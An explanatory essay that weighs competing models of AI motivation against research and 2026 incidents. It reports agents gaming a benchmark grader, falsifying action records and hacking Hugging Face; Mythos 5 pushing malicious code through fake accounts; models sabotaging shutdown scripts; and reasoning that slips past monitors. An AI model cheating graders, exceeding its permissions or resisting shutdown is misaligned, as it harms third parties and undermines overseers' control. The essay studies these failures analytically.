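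The paper is right that a score describes how well a hypothesis fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point when they treat the score as the evidence that a set of measurements provides. But an observer can often decide between two hypotheses by changing the situation. If someone replaces the cheese and the mouse runs to the new piece, the mouse did not want only the old one. This is harder with advanced AI because some of the situations that matter most, such as one where the system could take control without anyone stopping it, are hard to stage safely.

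*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also questions whether looking inside the system would help. It describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. A classifier that saw only a network's weights could not tell which task the network had learned, presumably because very different weights can perform the same task. This suggests that goals may be hard to read directly from weights, but it applies less to methods that record a network's activity while it works on a known problem.

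### An agent's goal and its beliefs

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method of that kind in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through grids with walls. The model could see the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

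A useless object did affect the model. When the researchers put a key in a grid that had no door, the model collected the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model collected it 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Unlike the key collector in Langosco's mazes, the model nearly always reached the goal when only one route was open, so the key distracted it but was not a rival goal.

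Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions but located walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many of the errors may have come from a false picture of the grid. An observer who looked only at the moves would have taken these errors as evidence that the model cared less about reaching the goal.

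The evidence comes from one model in a toy world, and the reconstruction is blurry. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Editing the activity at a single layer didn't change the moves, but editing all the layers together sometimes did, so it is not yet clear how the model uses the picture.

### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail because they steadily pursue the wrong goal or because they are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They give the example of a hot mess AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

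To separate the two, they gave models the same task many times. Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the club's system writes a pairing program 30 times, and a test gives each program 1 for passing and 0 for failing:

| Programs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
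|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test like this, incoherence equals the pass rate. The system that always fails counts as perfectly coherent, even if it fails only because the task is too hard for it. The system that passes 27 times counts as highly incoherent because its few failures are not typical of its behaviour. Incoherence describes the kind of error a system makes, not the number of errors.

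In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which are well behind current models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. On one question about disconnection, which they chose as an example because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time.

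Reasoning length had the clearest effect. On every type of task, models made more incoherent errors on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning might just reflect a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably more incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

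Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, as statistical theory predicts. Averaging five independent attempts cuts the variance to a fifth. In the middle row of the table, the variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 while the bias stayed the same, so incoherence would fall from 50% to 17%. The researchers confirmed the pattern with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 attempts. But an agent can't average over attempts when its action is irreversible, such as deleting a database. A larger reasoning budget made models more accurate and, except for Sonnet 4, slightly more coherent.

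### An artificial optimiser

The researchers also built a test case in which they knew the right goal exactly. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, and trained small networks, similar to language models, to predict its steps. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). Each network then descended on its own from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps each time.

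Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and variance made up more of the error that remained. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This matters for the optimiser model because it suggests that a system can have the right target and still be a poor optimiser. But *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from aiming at something else. Their bias is therefore a poor stand-in for a wrong goal.

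### The dispute over incoherence

The same critique objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. Suppose a new version of a model reduces bias² from 0.04 to 0.0004 and variance from 0.04 to 0.004. Its total error falls by about 95%, yet its incoherence rises from 50% to 91%. Few people would call the new version more incoherent. In a comment on the critique, a member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

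A system with consistent goals can also give inconsistent answers. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is consistent but easy to beat. Similarly, ten copies of the club's system might block a shutdown in ten different ways. An observer would find high variance by comparing their commands, but no variance by checking whether each copy was still running, since all ten would be.

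Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, has replied that a system with a secret plan would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct if the researchers measure the outcome the plan affects. But a system that behaves well whenever it might be observed would produce neither bias nor variance until it acted on its plan, and the study largely ignores such systems, according to the critique.

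Another commenter thought the effect of longer reasoning was trivial, since everyone makes more careless mistakes on harder tasks. Difficulty can produce this effect, although the hardest test in the table has the lowest incoherence. Suppose a model always passes 95 of 100 easy tests and always fails the other 5, perhaps because it lacks some piece of knowledge. Its incoherence is 0%. If it passes each of 100 harder tests half the time, its incoherence is 50%, although its goals are the same.

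Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the question itself could still explain why answers scatter more after longer reasoning. A short chain of reasoning may make only one answer look plausible, while longer chains can lead to several. The greater scatter might then have little to do with the model's character.

Sohl-Dickstein regards the link between task length and incoherence as extremely robust, and expects more capable models to take on longer tasks. A forecaster who wants to know what failures will look like may not need to know whether length or difficulty causes the incoherence. But the cause matters a good deal for a forecast about a fixed task, which becomes easier as models improve.

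The two sides disagree less about the effect of model size than they seem to. According to the critique, coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it improved in four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the overall picture depends on how one weighs the experiments, and claims only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent. The results support that claim, but not a forecast that superintelligence will behave incoherently.

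Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. A commenter on the critique argued that the measurements should be taken seriously because a very capable planner with the wrong goal would know which actions served that goal and would fail in the same way each time. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that training has not produced such a planner. This evidence is weak when the tasks are exam questions, because a model with a strange goal would usually have no reason to answer them wrongly.

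The study is also compatible with systems learning exactly what developers reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Better training can close the first gap without affecting the second. They didn't think the objectives in their own tasks were badly specified, but they worry that where objectives are badly specified, the second gap will come to account for most of the error. Training can produce consistent failures, as it did in the late version of o3, which became more honest or less honest to suit its grader.

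Consistency matters because scattered errors tend to cancel out. Suppose the club's system makes 100 unintended changes to its own access, each raising or lowering it by one unit. If the direction is random, its access will typically end up around 10 units from where it started. If a wrong goal makes every change an increase, its access rises by 100 units. A single random error can still cause a nuclear meltdown, but accumulating power takes something more like a goal.

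### Preferences in larger models

A year before the Hot Mess study, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models have more coherent preferences as they grow. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them say which they preferred. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options.

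They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for a model that sometimes changes its mind:

probability of preferring x to y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is worth 1 unit more than y on average, and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A poor fit would mean that no single ranking explains the answers.

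The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, preference cycles fell below 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models treated intermediate situations more like means to an end, valuing them by the outcomes they were likely to lead to. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities of those outcomes unrealistic. Models had a moderate preference for outcomes that would give them power without coercion, and this didn't change with scale. Larger models were strongly averse to coercive power. They also preferred not to have their values changed, which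 fits Omohundro's prediction that agents protect their goals. But the researchers asked models what they would prefer, and they say the results don't show that current models resist such changes.

Choosing between two descriptions is very different from acting. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but a pure maximiser would name that option every time.

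### Newer measurements

Later experiments have made the choices more realistic. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and required each model to start on the task it chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For choices between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

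Some of this may arise because weaker models often favour an option for its position on the page, which can create cycles without any conflict of values. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For choices between professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. The researchers prefer the figures for all the models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable as a description of behaviour, but a model can produce fewer cycles by losing its position bias, without acquiring values.

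The models' preferences were rather mundane. When offered a short and a long version of the same job, they were more inclined to choose the short one if the job was tedious, like sorting words, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and liked abstract questions similar to what they wrote about when free to choose. Wang and colleagues doubt that training rewarded these preferences. A preference for creative work is hardly an ambition for power, but it also fits badly with the view that the model purely optimises its training objective.

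Other tests have found limits to the coherence of models' preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. It concludes that models are less coherent than earlier work suggested, and that reasoning before answering matters more for coherence than model size. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found very few cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. But the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two.

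A consistent ranking may also fail to motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94.4% accuracy, averaged over seven models and four subjects. But Wang and colleagues note that trying to use such preferences to get better work out of the models had no reliable effect. An agent that wanted those outcomes in the ordinary sense should have tried harder, unless it doubted that the reward was real or was already doing its best.

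### How both findings can hold

The preference studies mostly test one short choice at a time and combine many answers. If a model chooses the parrot over a kayak in 80% of trials, the parrot will almost certainly be ahead after 30 trials, and the fitted ranking will look stable. Combining the answers removes much of the variation, as averaging attempts did for o4-mini. The Hot Mess study measures that variation, but only in the models' errors.

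Small errors are also more likely to spoil a long task than a short one. If a model carries out each step correctly 98% of the time, and a single error spoils the result, it completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time and a 100-step task about 13% of the time. Its failures will begin at different steps and lead to different results, even if it had the same goal throughout. Similarly, a chess player who always prefers winning to drawing can make different mistakes in different games.

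The club's system might therefore rank finishing the games above being shut down every time it was asked, yet lose track halfway through a plan to prevent the shutdown. Treating it as an optimiser would predict its answers well and its longer plans badly. Developers have good reason to teach it to notice and correct its own mistakes, because that would help it do ordinary work. It would then act on its preferences more reliably, even if they hadn't changed, and treating it as an optimiser would predict its plans better.

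## What each model predicts and what recent incidents showed

An ambitious agent, an optimiser, a character copied from fiction and a confused system could all delete the chess club's shutdown command, so behaviour in situations where the four would act differently is better evidence of motive. The table lists five such situations, where the optimiser's objective is assumed to be getting the season's games played.

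| Situation | Ambitious agent | Optimiser | Humanlike character | Incoherent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The season ends | Keeps control of the server, because it wants control for its own sake | Gives up control, because it has no more use for it | A conscientious character hands over, and a bossy one finds reasons to stay | Hands over in some runs and forgets in others |
| A successor with the same goal takes over | Resists, because another system will be in charge | Helps, because the games will still take place | Writes friendly handover notes, or resents its replacement | Starts to help, then loses track |
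| The club offers an honorary title but no extra access | Accepts eagerly, because it values rank | Doesn't care, unless the title would lead people to trust it with more | Thanks the club, as most people would | Gives an answer that depends on the wording of the offer |
| A rival system gets the games played first | Tries to outdo or discredit the rival | Stops, because the games have taken place | Congratulates the rival, or sulks | Goes on scheduling games that are already over |
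| It could raise its score unseen by cheating | Cheats if a high score brings standing | Doesn't bother, because a false score gets no games played | Cheats only if the character is dishonest | Cheats now and then, with no pattern |

The predictions in the optimiser's column change if the objective is the system's own score. The system would then cheat, treat the rival's success as a loss, and have no reason to help a successor that would get the credit. In those three rows, it would look much like an ambitious agent. The two would still behave differently when the season ended or the club offered an empty honour.

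The character model predicts very little until someone specifies the character. Once they do, it predicts consistent behaviour across the rows, so a system that is gracious to its successor will also be gracious to its rival. Recognising an incoherent system takes repeated runs, because any single run could fit one of the other columns.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

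*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Agents were assigned to break into programs through a specified weakness, but for an estimated 30–40% of the programs this was impossible. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had a method that produced the right answer to any task.

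The agents kept going because they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to look for clues. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* recounts that OpenAI had first said the models were after the solutions.

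Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
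| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping or empowering other agents | 21 |

Information about the grader was the main reason for about 60 of them. None of the categories is a wish for rank, although empowering the group comes closest to a wish for power. The interest in infrastructure and credentials is what instrumental convergence predicts of agents that don't know which obstacle they will meet next. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

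An encounter between two agents fits the successor row of the table. The agent that had started the message board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent the newcomer its notes and reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. An ambitious agent would have had a reason to keep its position.

The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of agents, and while active it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task, and when its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Although directing so many agents looks like a rise to power, losing interest when that power stops being useful is how an optimiser behaves.

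Agents also welcomed the success of others. When one made a breakthrough in the attack, another called it "BRILLIANT", reproduced it and shared the result. Hundreds left their own projects to join in. But they were not competing for a single prize, so this is a weaker test than the one in the rival row.

The simplest optimiser model, in which an agent pursues only its own score, doesn't explain all of this behaviour. Some agents risked or gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn about the grader. Many of them had little to lose, because they had little budget left or believed that the grader would fail them anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned before it agreed. Another agent dropped a similar experiment because the risk to its own task was too high. But agents also shared discoveries that could not help them, and one described the decision to end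 its run as a conflict between its gut and its sense of fairness.

These agents may have had an objective that included the group's success, or been playing the role of a loyal colleague. Wijk and colleagues mention a more mundane possibility, which a researcher suggested to them. The agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

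Character made a difference in a few places. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one decided to continue because the task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it", a common human excuse for wrongdoing. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, although the same agent had found the credentials that started the attack. A relentless optimiser would have vetoed the plan only if it expected the email to backfire. Such refusals were rare, and no agent tried to alert a human.

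The agents were often incoherent too. They set off false alarms, confidently predicted events that didn't happen, and sometimes undid each other's work. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Despite these scattered mistakes, the agents moved in a common direction, and more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined it.

One reason to trust the agents' written reasoning is that they showed little interest in falsifying it, though they tried hard to falsify the records of their actions. This suggests that they weren't writing it for a reader. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers didn't have time to check the counts carefully.

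The investigators also could not run the main model, an internal OpenAI system responsible for about 95% of the activity, so they could not test what it would do if the situation changed. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised this, along with the limited period and questions that OpenAI allowed. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

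The agents' conduct is better evidence than their stated reasons. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have stopped once they had them. They continued because of a belief about the grader, much as OpenAI's o3 had changed its behaviour to suit the grader in a controlled experiment. Their conduct therefore best fits an optimiser whose objective is to satisfy the grader, although this objective doesn't explain some of their cooperation.

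### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing models on a hacking challenge with internet access. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

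In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the attempt failed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of this as "a severe form of dishonesty". It also quotes AISI's admission that the test's design, which switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, enabled the behaviour to some degree.

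The model's task was only to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it treated the maintainer as a way in. A person who invented a crowd of supporters to bully a stranger would probably seem malicious, but the model often wrote that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack resulted from a factual mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it more likely that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but still treated the developers as part of the test.

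AISI's researchers then tested whether a mistaken belief explained the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe replaying the incident in simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful and outside the task.

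After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be both. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

The order stopped most of the attacks, but none stopped because of the information about harm. A model that had merely made a mistake should have stopped once it had the facts, and one that wanted to dominate the maintainer would have had little reason to obey the order. The results fit an optimiser that gives some weight to instructions and almost none to strangers' interests. They also fit an obedient character who doesn't think about people outside the job, though the difference matters little to the maintainer. The three remaining attacks may have been incoherence, since the same summary usually led the model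 to stop.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the replays were simulated. A model that noticed this could have attacked because it knew nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too often.

Mythos 5's stated reasons were a poor guide to its behaviour. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project included a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants have the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one and counted how often they appeared. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless reasoning should sometimes have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

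Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes motivated reasoning, along with a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The character model can explain motivated reasoning, since people often rationalise in this way. Reinforcement learning could also produce it without human examples. If a model decides against the only approach that works, it fails the task, and training makes the reasoning that led to that decision less likely. Nobody outside Anthropic has the training details needed to test this.

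It is hard to judge a model's character by talking to it, because its answers can differ from its actions. Mythos 5 could give a decent answer about the maintainer and attack the same person when left to work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves said an attack would harm real people. But only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

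The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was evaluating its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. This case again falls under the last row of the table. As with the tests for reward-seeking, an experiment can't settle the question if the model recognises it as a test.

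In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability. If cheating came from optimisation alone, we might expect the rate to rise as models got better at spotting opportunities, unless they also got better at predicting when they would be caught. AISI's explanation is that the details of training shape the behaviour, which would allow models of similar ability to differ in character.

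### The dispute over shutdown

An earlier dispute was about the same kind of act that began the chess club's story. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a message saying that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown mechanism and finished the series. In some runs they did this even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

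Many people took this as a sign of a survival drive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear, because the models were told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. They repeated the experiment and told the models that the shutdown took priority over the unfinished problems, and the models complied.

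An agent that placed a high value on its own survival would have had the same reason to resist under either wording. The result therefore counts against a strong survival drive in those models, and against the view that they were like the coffee robot, whose fixed objective gives it a reason to resist whatever it is told. The result fits better with a system that was trying to work out what its instructions required and sometimes got the priorities wrong.

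Palisade later tested more models and more wordings, and found that some still interfered with shutdown after explicit instructions not to. In some conditions, a model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda were at least partly right. But ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally has more authority than a user's message.

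Palisade also found that evoking self-preservation, such as by warning the model that it would never run again, affected how often it resisted. This effect could reveal a wish to survive, or the wording could bring out a character from the many stories in which a machine fights for its life. Even an optimiser might respond to the warning, because a permanent shutdown would prevent it from finishing the problems later.

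The first row of the table suggests a cleaner test, in which the researchers announce the shutdown after the model has solved the last problem. A model that had interfered only to finish the series would then let the computer shut down. One that still disabled the shutdown mechanism would either value its own continuation or be playing a character who does. Repeating the test in different conversational settings would help to separate these two explanations, since a character should be easier to change than a final goal.

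The models' written reasoning is of limited help in identifying their motives. A model that disables a shutdown script will naturally mention the unfinished problems because they are in its instructions, and it might do so whatever its motive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda learned more by changing one sentence of the instructions than they could have by asking the model why it acted.

### The cost of choosing the wrong model

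Someone who expects an AI to have ambitions will look for signs of hostility, such as resentment, threats or plots against people. A monitor would have found little of this in the OpenAI agents. When Wijk and colleagues searched for reasoning about how to deceive humans, they found only rare and weak examples, and the strongest concerned ordinary steps in the attack, such as giving a harmful change a harmless description. The agents broke into Hugging Face because it might have had something they could use, not out of hostility towards it.

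Motivated reasoning can hide harm from a monitor too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, involving Mythos 5. According to that analysis, the company's monitor for past activity would probably not have flagged what the model did, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. A monitor that checked whose systems a model was acting on, and whether the owner had agreed, would not need to detect malice.

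Choosing the ambition model can also lead to the wrong remedy. If Palisade's models had wanted to survive, a promise to run them again might have helped, but one clear sentence was enough to stop the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested from resisting shutdown. Similarly, giving the agents more status could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but removing the impossible tasks from the benchmark might have done a lot to prevent it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted to retire ExploitGym for that reason.

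Looking only at the objective also leads to wrong predictions. A forecaster who knew exactly how OpenAI scored ExploitGym would have expected the agents to hand in the answers they had worked out on the first night and stop. The attack depended on a false belief about the grader, which was not part of the scoring rule. The forecaster would also have had no reason to expect one agent to refuse and another to veto an email.

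An objective also doesn't always explain the means. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. Anthropic regards the attack as an attempt to force the maintainer to reconsider, which would make it instrumental. But a politely revised version would have had a much better chance of being accepted. The attack looks more like the behaviour of an aggrieved programmer, and language models learn from text that contains many examples of such behaviour. If the agent had continued its attacks after the project accepted its code, that would have been stronger evidence of wounded pride.

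The chess club could make either mistake. If the engineer reads the system's messages only for signs of rebellion, she could miss it taking over a member's computer to run its searches, since it might do that without writing anything hostile. She could also track only the number of finished games and not notice that the system had insulted a member who complained, or deleted the wrong records because it had lost track of its task.

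Some precautions work whichever model of advanced AI is right. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the AI systems in them behave as expected. If the club's system can access only the games, the engineer doesn't have to work out its motive before Friday.
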